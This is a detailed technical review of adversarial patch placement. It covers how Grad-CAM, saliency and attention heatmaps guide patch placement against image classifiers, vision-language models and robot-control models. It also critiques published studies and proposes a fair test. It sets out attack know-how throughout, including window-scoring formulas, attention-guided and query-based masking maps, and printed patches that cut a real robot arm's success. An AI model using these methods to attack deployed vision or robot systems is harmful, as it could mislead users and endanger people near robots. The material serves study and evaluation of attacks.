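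This is a rough model, since each cell also depends on parts of the image well outside its own area. But it explains why position mattered so little for the patches that Karmon and colleagues optimised over many positions. If a patch adds enough to the target score, what it covers hardly matters.

Attention maps can't distinguish the true class from the target. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much this matters, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed image squares in the order given by each heatmap and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, which is lower if the heatmap ranks the important squares early. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, attention rollout 0.413 and a random order 0.512. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all classes, using absolute gradients, the score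 rose to 0.475. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order on this model thus depended on specifying which class to explain.

### Where the estimate fails

The linear formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. To second order, the missing term is ½ Σ H_ij d_i d_j, where H contains the rates at which the gradients change. If the pixels change ten times as much, the linear term grows tenfold and the second-order term grows a hundredfold. The formula's error therefore tends to be larger for a white patch on a dark area, which might change each pixel by 0.8, than for a faint pattern, which might change each by 0.03. The patch also switches many of the network's internal units on or off, so the original gradient no longer describes the network's behaviour.

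*Saturation* causes a different kind of error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients correctly assigns x a value of 2 × ½ = 1, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second. An image region with more than enough evidence for the right answer can have a small gradient for the same reason, even if covering it would make the model answer incorrectly.

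The softmax step saturates too. If a two-class model scores the correct class 3.5 higher than the other, its confidence is 97%. A patch that lowers this lead by 7 reduces the confidence to 3%, a fall of 94 percentage points, but the gradient of the confidence at the starting point predicts a fall of only 20 points. In this two-class case, saturation shrinks all the gradients in an image by the same factor, so the order of positions doesn't change. The attacker can avoid the problem by using the difference between the class scores instead of the confidence or the loss.

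Saturation does more harm when averaging loss gradients over many images. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. All else being equal, an image with a p_y of 97% counts about one seventeenth as much as an image with a p_y of 50%, so the average map mostly reflects images that are hard for the model to classify.

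Averaging also lets positive and negative gradients *cancel*. Suppose that a pixel has a gradient of 0.4 on half of the images and −0.4 on the other half. The average is zero, but the average absolute value is 0.4. Which of the two is right depends on the attack:

- If the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every image, the signed average is correct, because the pattern really would help on half of the images and hurt on the others.
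- If the attacker adapts the change to each image, the average absolute value is correct.
- If the attacker pastes the same patch on every image, the gain at a pixel is the average of g_i (t_i − x_i). This requires the average of g_i x_i as well as the average of g_i, since the patch replaces different pixels each time.

The same choice arises for an attacker who sums a vision transformer's sensitivity over many images to pick a position for a backdoor trigger.

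Grad-CAM's main weakness is its low resolution. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell spans 32 pixels. PatchMap's positions are two pixels apart, so each cell contains 256 of them. A 25-pixel patch can fit inside one cell, and before the map is enlarged, it has a single value for all the positions where the patch does. Enlarging the map smooths the steps between cells but adds no information. Nishankar and colleagues traced the square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of three transformer models to the same 7-by-7 grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from them are much worse at distinguishing classes.

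The input gradient has a value for every pixel, but it is noisy. Nishankar and colleagues measured what share of each map's total falls on the object, using 1,000 photographs with exact outlines. On ResNet-50, the share was 44% for the gradient and 58% for Grad-CAM. On a standard vision transformer, it was 30% for the gradient and 56% for Grad-CAM. A map with no information would reach 18%, the average share of the image that the objects cover. However, placing a patch on the object helps an attacker only a little, as the small gains from PatchMap's segmentation rule showed.

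### Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with the model. In the best-known demonstration, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

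Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. Guided backpropagation maps, and maps that combine guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the order of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

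Object outlines appear in an integrated-gradients heatmap partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so bright shapes show up whatever the model has learned. Convolution adds a bias towards edges. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's nearby outputs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. An attacker who used such a map could end up placing every patch on edges or bright areas, regardless of the model.

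Later work questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can also fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and points out that the original tests compared maps without their signs. A clear pass shows only that a map depends on the model, and is no evidence that the map's highest point is a good place for a patch.

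Photographs don't come with a correct heatmap to compare against, so many researchers check whether the map's peak falls on the main object. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) show in *HiLRP* that this check is weak, because on photographs with large, central objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame gets a nearly perfect score even though it ignores both the image and the model. A backdoored model offers something closer to a correct heatmap, since its maker knows where the trigger is.

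Tests of faithfulness alter the image and compare the change in the model's output with the heatmap. One test in the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* changed 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlated the output changes with the heatmap values of those pixels. The average correlations for 13 methods on eight models all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. The benchmark's test has little bearing on patches, because PatchMap's largest patches cover more than ten times as many pixels.

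The benchmark's comparison between architectures is more useful to an attacker, because it shows that the best heatmap method for a CNN may not be the best for a transformer. The rankings of methods by how often their peak fell on the object correlated only weakly between models (0.35 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Grad-CAM did well on ResNet-50, but on one version of EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention, its peak fell on the object less often than a random point would.

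Removing larger parts of the image does separate the methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanked out all 196 squares of a vision transformer's input one by one, once from the most important to the least and once in reverse. The score is the difference between the areas under the two confidence curves, so higher is better. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, and AGCAM, which weights attention by the gradient, scored 0.37. The paper's own method, BiCAM, which also keeps evidence against a class, scored 0.38. The two methods that account for how the model uses information scored clearly higher than attention rollout, which only tracks where the information comes from.

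These results also depend on what takes the place of the missing squares. Poolpol and colleagues compared four options, including a black and a white value far outside the normal range of the scans, and attention masking, which excludes a square from the model's calculation altogether. The scores are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout |
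|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With extreme black squares, the heatmaps were hardly better than a random order, because the squares disrupted the model wherever they were placed. Poolpol and colleagues make the same claim about fixed values in general, but in their results the heatmaps still clearly beat a random order with white squares. They recommend attention masking, which measures the effect of removing part of the image without adding anything to it. These results come from a single model that classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly.

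An attacker can't remove a square without putting something in its place, so the rows with replaced pixels are more relevant to them. The black squares are an extreme case, since no printed patch can go that far outside the normal range. But an optimised patch also disrupts the model through its content, and the stronger that effect is, the less an attacker gains from a map of what the model relies on.

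## Placing a patch on an image classifier with a heatmap

Attacks that use a heatmap usually choose the patch's position first and then optimise its content there. The common procedure has three steps:

1. The attacker computes a heatmap of the clean image for some class, usually the correct one. A gradient map or a Grad-CAM map requires the image, the class label and the model's weights. An attacker without the weights uses a substitute model.
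2. The attacker picks the window of the patch's size with the highest total score. This requires no further access to the model.
3. The attacker optimises the pixels in that window, which takes many gradient steps on the target or a substitute, or many queries. A targeted attack also needs a target class.

The attacker therefore needs the image in advance, which someone using a printed patch doesn't have.

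*Seeing Isn't Believing* follows this order. It uses a Grad-CAM map from a substitute ResNet-50 to guide the placement, and a generator network then produces a realistic-looking patch. The paper computes the map from the score of the "target class", which in descriptions of Grad-CAM can mean the attacker's target or just the class being explained. If it means the attacker's target, the map would show where not to put the patch.

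### Combining Grad-CAM with a map of visibility

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, look for a position where the model is vulnerable and people are unlikely to notice a change. They divide the Grad-CAM value J_p at each pixel p by a measure of visual sensitivity, 1/(σ_p + λ). Here σ_p measures how much the picture varies around the pixel, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by a reciprocal is the same as multiplying, so the score of a window is

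G = Σ J_p (σ_p + λ),

summed over the pixels in the window. To get σ_p, they take the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation, and then its square root. A straight vertical edge therefore gets a low value, since the picture hardly changes along it. A window scores highly only if it has both high Grad-CAM values and texture. The attack then optimises the pixels towards the target class while keeping the changes hard to see.

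Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The target class was "toaster", and the patch measured 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. They attacked two CNNs (ResNet-50 and VGG16) and two sizes of Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that mostly applies attention within local windows. The targeted attack success rate was between 99.1% and 99.6% on all four models.

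Such high rates are weak evidence that the placement helped, because the LaVAN attack of Karmon and colleagues, which has no heatmap step, also scored high in the same tests. It reached 100% on ResNet-50 and the larger Swin model, 99.7% on the smaller Swin model and 93.6% on VGG16. On face recognition, LaVAN had a higher ASR than IAP on all four models.

An ablation, which removes or changes one component of a method at a time, could show what the placement rule contributes. Dutta and Zhang report numerical ablations only on the larger Swin model. They vary the patch's size, the penalty on visible changes, the update rule and the number of steps, but not the placement rule. They report no success rate for random placement, Grad-CAM alone or texture alone, so the heatmap's contribution to the attack is unknown.

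A placement ablation would be most informative for small patches. The ASR was 72.2% for a patch covering 2% of the image, 90.7% at 4% and 99.4% at 14%, so a better position could add up to 28 percentage points at the smallest size but less than one at the largest. The ablation would also have to separate the effects of the two maps. The attack takes larger optimisation steps in textured areas, so a textured window could do well even if its Grad-CAM value contributed nothing.

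The black-box version takes its Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 and attacks five other CNNs. Its untargeted ASR was between 89% and 97% on 500 images per model, with up to 12,000 queries per image, all used on the patch's content. That many queries would almost cover the 12,544 positions on PatchMap's grid, so an attacker allowed that many could also test many positions directly.

Dutta and Zhang report that the window search causes most of the attack's extra running time, and suggest checking fewer positions. A table of running totals would make the search fast without skipping any positions.

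### Comparing the most and least salient positions

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) tested heatmap placement in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*. They attacked ResNet-50, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes as targets. Their heatmap was a saliency map, computed from the gradient of the model's confidence in the image's correct class. They expected a patch to work best at the most salient position, because it would cover the main evidence for the correct class and replace it with evidence for the target.

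For each target class, they optimised patches in three ways: at the most salient position of each training image, at the least salient position, and at random positions. Each patch had to work on many images, as in the work of Brown and colleagues. They then tested every patch at all three kinds of position on new images, which gives nine combinations of training and test position.

Success depended so strongly on the target class that they reported the best, middle and worst 15 classes separately. The table gives the average targeted ASR for the middle and worst groups:

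| Target classes | Patch optimised at | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | most salient | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Middle 15 | random | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Middle 15 | least salient | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Worst 15 | most salient | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Worst 15 | random | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Worst 15 | least salient | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

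The heatmap contains some information about where a finished patch will work. For patches optimised at random positions, the ASR was 13 points higher at the most salient position than at the least salient one in the middle group, and 19 points higher in the worst group. Compared with a random position, the most salient position raised the ASR by 1 point in the best group, 6 in the middle group and 8 in the worst.

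Fendley and colleagues call the gain from high saliency slight and not statistically significant, and they recommend random positions because they are nearly as effective and take less work. They don't say which significance test they used. The standard deviations in their tables measure the spread between target classes, which is large, so a test that compared two positions within each class would be more sensitive. For the hardest targets, the rise from 0.35 to 0.43 may also be large enough to matter.

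Matching the test position to the training position mattered more than saliency. Patches optimised and tested at the least salient positions did as well as those optimised and tested at the most salient ones. Both scored 0.89 in the middle group, and in the worst group the least salient positions scored 0.50 and the most salient 0.48. Both did better than patches optimised and tested at random positions. Fendley and colleagues don't explain this, but one possibility is that the least salient windows are mostly plain background near the border, so a patch optimised for them always has similar surroundings. If so, a consistent kind of position may help more than a salient one.

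The target class mattered more than either. Patches optimised at the most salient positions succeeded on 98% of images when the target was "gas mask" and 17% when it was "alp".

Fendley and colleagues don't give the patch's size for this experiment, though in their other experiments success drops sharply when the patch is narrower than 30% of the image. They say they tested on 512 images, but the rates they list for single classes are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they used 128. With 128 images, a rate of 0.85 for one class has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

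### Choosing a square by attention

For a vision transformer, an attacker can restrict the search to the 196 squares into which the model cuts the image. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, choose among them by attention. Write a_j(h, i) for the weight that item i gives to square j in head h, one of a layer's parallel attention calculations. The score of square j is

s_j = Σ a_j(h, i),

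summed over all heads and items in one layer, the fifth by default. A square has a high score if the other items draw on it heavily. The attacker picks the highest-scoring square and spends 250 steps optimising its pixels, with no limit on how much they change. The full attack also includes a loss term that makes the other items draw even more on the altered square.

Fu and colleagues left this term out when they compared three ways of choosing the square: at random, by the average absolute gradient of its pixels, and by attention. The optimisation was otherwise the same. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and ran the random and gradient rules on three CNNs as well. The table shows the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly after an untargeted attack on one square, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

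| Model | Random | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| DeiT-Small | 7.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| DeiT-Base | 24.8 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4 | 12.7 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6 | 24.0 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.1 | 22.6 | – |

Choosing the patch's position by attention worked better than choosing it at random on all three transformers, but only by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points, or about 30 of 2,500 images on each of the two smaller models and about 66 on the largest. A patch on a random square already made DeiT-Small fail on more than 92% of images, so there was little left to gain.

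How well the attention rule works also depends on the layer. On DeiT-Base, accuracy after the attack ranged from 21.0% to 24.0% across the first six layers, a spread slightly larger than the rule's gain over random choice. Layer 5 gave 21.0% in this comparison but 22.1% in the main one. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so gaps of about one point may be noise. Adding the attention term to the loss lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%, a slightly larger effect than choosing the square well.

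On the CNNs, the gradient rule lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 9.4 points more than random choice did. On the two smaller transformers, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 4.3 points less than random choice. One possible reason is that an input gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which barely alter the attention weights. Fu and colleagues show that faint noise over the whole image barely alters a transformer's attention maps, while their attack on one square alters them a lot.

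The gradient rule's advantage on CNNs shrank as the number of attacked squares grew. With four squares, random choice was slightly better on all three ResNets. On ResNet-50, it left 0.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 1.0% for the gradient rule, a difference of about 11 images. If the difference is real, it may be because the highest-scoring squares tend to be neighbours, while random squares disturb different parts of the picture.

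Another attack on vision transformers works well without using a heatmap to choose a position. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) removed the choice of square from Patch-Fool to compare only the loss functions. Its losses did better than Patch-Fool's and reduced accuracy to 0% on two small vision transformers. On a larger model with bigger input images, they reduced accuracy to 1.9% with a patch covering 0.17% of the image.

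### Why the results disagree

On ResNet-50, Fu and colleagues found that using gradients to choose where to place an altered square clearly helped, but Fendley and colleagues found that patches optimised at the most and least salient positions worked equally well. The experiments differ in several ways that affect how useful a heatmap is.

Fu and colleagues made each patch for a single image, so gradient size is a suitable score for placement. Fendley and colleagues used the same patch on every image, and a saliency map doesn't account for the patch's fixed content.

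*The attacker's goal* also differs. Fu and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, so hiding or disturbing the evidence for the right answer could be enough. Fendley and colleagues needed the model to choose a particular class, but they used a map of the correct class, which can't show where it is easiest to add evidence for a target such as a gas mask.

Even within one experiment, it matters whether the patch is optimised before or after its position is chosen. When Fendley and colleagues tested patches already optimised at random positions, the patches did 13 to 19 points better at high-saliency positions than at low-saliency ones. The advantage disappeared when they optimised separate patches for each kind of position. A saliency map is therefore more useful to an attacker with a finished patch than to one who can adapt the patch to any position.

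*Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (2019) found that a joint search over position and content repeatedly settled on similar positions in the same image, and that the resulting patterns succeeded more often than patches made for many positions. But when moved to ten random places, each finished pattern mostly worked only near its original position, much like the face recognition patches of Wei and colleagues.

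Patch size limits how much any placement rule can improve an attack. IAP's 14% patches succeed almost every time, and four squares of 16 by 16 pixels, together covering 2% of the image, make all of Fu and colleagues' models fail on about 99% of images or more. At these sizes, position would make little measurable difference even if the heatmap were perfect.

A weak baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of a placement method. In PatchMap, fixed positions did worse than random ones, so the segmentation rule of Kimhi and colleagues appeared to help about twice as much when compared with a fixed position as with a random one. Comparing the most salient position with the least salient one has the same problem, since an attacker without a heatmap would not deliberately choose the least salient position.

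### A fair test of a placement heatmap

A fair test should hold everything constant except the rule that chooses the position:

- Every rule gets the same images, patch size, goal and number of optimisation steps. The patch should be small enough that a random position succeeds on perhaps half of the images, so that a better position can make a difference.
- The attacker optimises the content anew at each position, from the same kind of starting pixels. A separate test with fixed content would answer the question for someone who already has a patch.
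- The comparison includes random positions, the centre of the image, positions chosen by segmentation, and the best position found by trying all of them.

Write A_h for the ASR at the position chosen by the heatmap, A_r for the average at random positions and A_b for the ASR at the best position. The share of the gap recovered, as calculated earlier for the segmentation rule, is

(A_h − A_r) / (A_b − A_r).

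A_b will be too high if it is simply the best of many results, because optimisation can succeed or fail by luck. To avoid this, the experimenter can use one run to choose the position with the best loss or model confidence, then measure success there in a second run with new starting pixels.

The test should also account for computing time. An attacker who skips the heatmap could use that time to try a second random position and keep whichever patch works better. Skipping a single gradient map saves little time, but skipping a slow masking map could save enough to matter.

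None of the main studies meets all of these conditions:

| Study | Heatmap | Content optimised at the tested position? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fendley and colleagues | gradient | for each kind of position | random, least salient |
| Fu and colleagues | gradient, attention | yes | random |
| Dutta and Zhang | Grad-CAM combined with texture | yes | no other position |
| Kimhi and colleagues | none | no | random, fixed, segmentation, all positions |

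The study by Fu and colleagues comes closest in content, and the one by Kimhi and colleagues comes closest in its baselines. The gain that *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports from heatmap placement on traffic signs may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because signs usually have a plain shape and a few large symbols.

Combining the two approaches would be feasible on a coarse grid. A 50-pixel patch that moves 16 pixels at a time has 121 possible positions on a 224-pixel image. Running 250 optimisation steps at each position for 200 images would take about 6 million steps. One step takes roughly as much compute as three ordinary predictions, so the total would equal about 18 million predictions, less than a fifth of what Kimhi and colleagues ran for PatchMap. The second run for A_b would add less than 1%.

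## Placing a patch on vision-language and robot-control models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and returns text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and returns movements for a robot. For both, which part of the image matters depends on the text. A patch near the drawer might make the robot fail to open it but have little effect when the instruction is to pick up a book.

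### A heatmap that depends on the words

In a typical design, a vision transformer encodes the image squares, a further step converts the results into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model processes squares and words as one sequence. Each word therefore has attention weights over the image squares. Arranging these weights on the image grid gives an attention map for that word. Computing the map requires one ordinary run of the model and no gradient.

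To choose a single position, an attacker has to combine the maps of several words. Averaging the maps favours squares that get some weight from many words, while taking the maximum favours squares that get a lot of weight from one word. Suppose that in a ten-word instruction, square A gets a weight of 0.30 from "drawer" and nothing from the other nine words, while square B gets 0.05 from each word. B has the higher average (0.05 against 0.03), but A has the higher maximum (0.30 against 0.05).

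Attack success also has to be defined differently for these models. An image has no single correct caption, so researchers measure how similar the model's text is to a reference text. For robots, they count failed tasks, including some that the robot would have failed without the patch.

### Attention and sensitivity to small changes

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, measured whether attention predicts where a small change has the most effect. Their attack is targeted: it tries to make a model describe a picture as if it showed something else, such as two giraffes in a zoo. They took 10 images and 5 target texts, and sampled 20 random regions for each of the 50 combinations, which gave 1,000 measurements. For each region they

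1. averaged the attention that the region received before any change,
2. took one gradient step that altered only the pixels in that region,
3. recorded how much the attack's loss changed.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, regions that received more attention showed larger changes in loss. Kwak and colleagues call the correlation strong but show the coefficient only in charts.

The 1,000 measurements come from only ten images, so they contain less independent information than measurements from 1,000 different images would. Kwak and colleagues also calculated the correlation for every layer and chose the layer with the highest value, which tends to overstate the correlation. The best layer was the 29th on Qwen3-VL-8B, the 17th on LLaVA-7B and the 6th on LLaVA-13B, so the best layer in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another. The researchers didn't compare attention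 with a simple outline of the main object, which might predict sensitivity just as well.

Their full attack uses an attention map that Qwen3-VL-8B produces while captioning the image, averaged over the words of the caption. To test the map's contribution, they ran the same attack on high-attention, random and low-attention regions. The table shows the targeted attack success rate (ASR), in percent, where success means that a separate language model rated the caption's similarity to the target text above 0.5:

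| Model under attack | High attention | Random | Low attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.8 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.8 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

The new attack scored 4.6 points higher on Gemini and 1.9 points higher on Qwen with high-attention regions than with random ones. With 1,000 images, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain on Qwen could be noise. M-Attack, an earlier method that samples regions at random from the whole image, reached 36% on Gemini. With random regions, the new attack reached 47.2%, so about 11 of the 16 points between the two methods come from other parts of the design.

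These attacks change each region only faintly, altering no pixel by more than 16/255 (about 6% of its range), whereas a pasted patch replaces the pixels completely. The correlation therefore supports using attention to place faint changes, but is only indirect evidence about where to place patches.

### Why repeated changes to one region lose value

The attack runs for 300 rounds and changes a pixel by 1/255 per round. A pixel that moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit after 16 rounds.

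The model's attention also moves away from the altered region. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so any attention that one region loses goes to the others. Write m for the region's share of attention before the attack and Δ for the share it loses. If the attack leaves the model's unnormalised scores for all other squares unchanged, the weight of each of those squares grows by the same factor:

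1 + Δ/(1 − m).

Kwak and colleagues tested this on 1,000 image and text pairs by attacking the 10% of squares with the most attention. That region's share fell from about 39% to 20%, which gives a factor of about 1.3. The table compares the formula's prediction with their measurements, as the average weight per square in thousandths:

| Squares, ranked by attention | Before | Predicted after | Measured after |
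|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (attacked) | 6.84 | – | 3.45 |
| Next 10% | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.49 |
| Remaining 80% | 1.11 | 1.47 | 1.42 |

The prediction is roughly right on average. For individual images, the predicted and measured changes in attention outside the attacked region had a correlation of 0.41. This is separate from the correlation between attention and loss.

Kwak and colleagues conclude that an attack should start at the most attended region and then move to the next. Their attack has ten stages, each drawing its regions from a larger part of the image than the last. It averaged 49% ASR on four models, compared with 35% for a version that stayed on one region. They attribute this gap to the sequence alone, but the full attack could also alter a much larger area. A comparison with the same regions in a random order would separate the effect of order from that of area.

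A printed patch has no limit on how much it can change each pixel, and it stays in one place, so the order of regions has no direct equivalent. The shift in attention could still matter, because if a patch disrupts the region a model relies on most, the model may rely more on the rest of the image.

### Choosing a window for a robot

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used attention to place an actual patch. They assume an attacker who sees only the first K camera frames of a task and must then leave the patch unchanged. Their map takes the last of these frames and gives each image square the largest attention weight it receives from any word of the instruction:

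S(j) = max over words w of a_w(j),

where a_w(j) is the attention from word w to square j. They place the patch in the window of 3 by 3 squares, or 42 by 42 pixels, with the highest total S, and then optimise its content with gradients from the model.

Wang and colleagues compared this rule only with random placement, on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, one of four sets of tasks in a simulated robotics benchmark. With everything else the same, attention-based placement consistently gave a higher ASR. They show the results in a chart without giving an average, and leave comparisons with stronger placement rules to future work. It is therefore unclear whether using the map works better than simply putting the patch near the object named in the instruction.

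The choice of frame also made a small difference. With K = 30, a map from the last frame gave an average ASR of 81.0% over the four sets, compared with 77.7% for a map averaged over all 30 frames. With K = 10, the rates were 58.7% and 58.0%. One likely reason is that the arm and the objects move, so a map averaged over many frames partly reflects their earlier positions.

These rates count every failed task as a success for the attack. In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of model, OpenVLA, without an attack and found that it failed 11.6% to 46.3% of the time across the four sets, with an average of 23.5%. On one set, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 33.4% with K = 10, while Zhang and colleagues measured a 15.3% failure rate without an attack, so about half of the failures under attack might have happened anyway.

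Wang and colleagues also mounted an 18-centimetre printed patch in front of a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The only comparison was with an unaltered scene, so the trials don't show how much a plain sheet of paper, or the same patch elsewhere, would have lowered success.

Zhang and colleagues used attention to guide faint changes to the camera image. Their map comes from the vision encoder, so it doesn't depend on the instruction, and it mostly highlights the robot arm. One variant multiplies the gradient by the attention map, and another changes only the top 10% of squares. The table shows the average failure rate in percent for two limits on the change per pixel:

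| Limit | Whole image | Attention-weighted | Top 10% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 39.15 | 47.35 | 39.10 |
| 4/255 | 90.70 | 92.40 | 91.38 |

Changing a tenth of the squares worked as well as changing all of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a random tenth, so the result may show only that a small area is enough. The gain from weighting is also hard to explain, because they describe each update as using only the sign of the weighted gradient, and a positive weight doesn't change that sign.

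### Covering regions and comparing the answers

An attacker who can't read a model's attention weights can still make a masking map. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, do this with nothing but the model's text answers. They divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, black out one cell at a time and ask the model the same question again. A cell's score is

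1 − similarity(new answer, original answer),

where a text encoder measures how close the two answers are in meaning. The map takes 50 queries, one for the original image and one for each cell. It depends on the question as well as the image, since covering a cell matters only if it changes the answer to that question.

The attack then alters up to four cells, in descending order of score. Ai and colleagues compared this order with a random one. The table shows the average similarity between the model's answer and the target text "Unknown" on a classification task. A similarity above 0.8 counts as a successful attack.

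| Model | No attack | Up to 4 random cells | Up to 2 top-ranked cells | Up to 4 top-ranked cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.409 | 0.714 | 0.749 | 0.862 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.438 | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.849 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.385 | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.875 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.473 | 0.688 | 0.772 | 0.839 |

Two top-ranked cells did better than four random ones on all four models, so the map roughly halves the area that an attacker needs to alter. With four cells, the ranking accounts for 30% to 41% of the rise in similarity, and random cells would produce the rest. Ai and colleagues didn't test cells from the centre of the image or from the main object, which would be a harder comparison.

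Covering cells without adding noise barely changed the answers. On three models, average similarity to the original answer stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while optimised noise lowered it to between 0.54 and 0.56. The map is thus useful even though the attack doesn't work by hiding parts of the image. Cells that have a small effect when covered seem to have a much larger one when an attacker optimises their content.

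Ai and colleagues call the altered cells patches and describe replacing them with noise, but in most experiments they also limit the change to 16/255 per pixel, so their results are closer to those of Kwak and colleagues than to those for a printed patch. It is also unclear how many model runs the attack needs. They report that it typically takes 100 to 300, but their settings list 100 steps per cell with 200 noise samples per step, and the method checks the model's answer for every sample. That would be 20,000 queries for one cell, which makes the 50 queries for the map negligible.

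A masking map scores each cell separately. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the answer "dog" unchanged, so both cells would get a low score even if altering them together would change the answer. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such interactions, and argue that testing combinations would take too many queries.

The maps also differ between models for the same image, so a map from a substitute model may identify the wrong cells for the target model. Sensitive cells vary between images as well. When Ai and colleagues altered the same cells in every image, the attack needed more queries and was less effective.

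Kwak and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer, since their map from one open model helped against ten others. Against LLaVA-7B, the ASR was 69% with its own map and 67% with a map from Qwen3-VL-8B. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, it was 61% with the LLaVA-7B map and 65% with the Qwen3-VL-8B map. The map from the target's own model family was slightly better each time, but the difference was only 2 to 4 percentage points because the attack depends only partly on the map.

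### Patches trained to work anywhere

An attacker can also train the patch's content so that its position matters less. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) optimised one patch over random positions and angles on an OpenVLA model. One term in their objective rewards the patch for drawing attention from the instruction's most influential words, wherever the patch is placed. Wang and colleagues instead put the patch where attention already is.

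Lu and colleagues then tested the patch on related models without using those models' gradients. On one of them, OpenVLA-oft-w, the patch reduced task success from 98.25% to 5.75%, while the best of six earlier objectives reduced it to 41.25%. These figures are for a patch trained on a model of simulated scenes. A patch trained on a model of real-world scenes reduced task success to 40.25%.

The attention term contributed little, far less than the terms that push the patched image's internal features away from those of the clean image. Without the attention term, average task success on another set of models was 62.5%, compared with 61.5% for the full method. Without the feature terms, it rose to 85.75%.

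Lu and colleagues chose sites where the patch wouldn't cover objects in the scene, and it still worked. But they used fixed sites for each set of tasks and didn't compare positions, so their results don't show how much the patch's effect depends on its position.

A patch trained at a single position can fail when it is moved. *TAPDreamer* (2026) tests patches on FastWAM, a robot-control model that also predicts how the scene will develop. Patches optimised separately for each of the four corners all reduced task success to 0%. When the upper-left patch was moved to the other three corners, the robot succeeded on 93.5% to 95% of tasks, about as often as with a patch of random pixels. At this patch size, all four corners worked equally well for patches optimised there, so a heatmap could not have improved the result.

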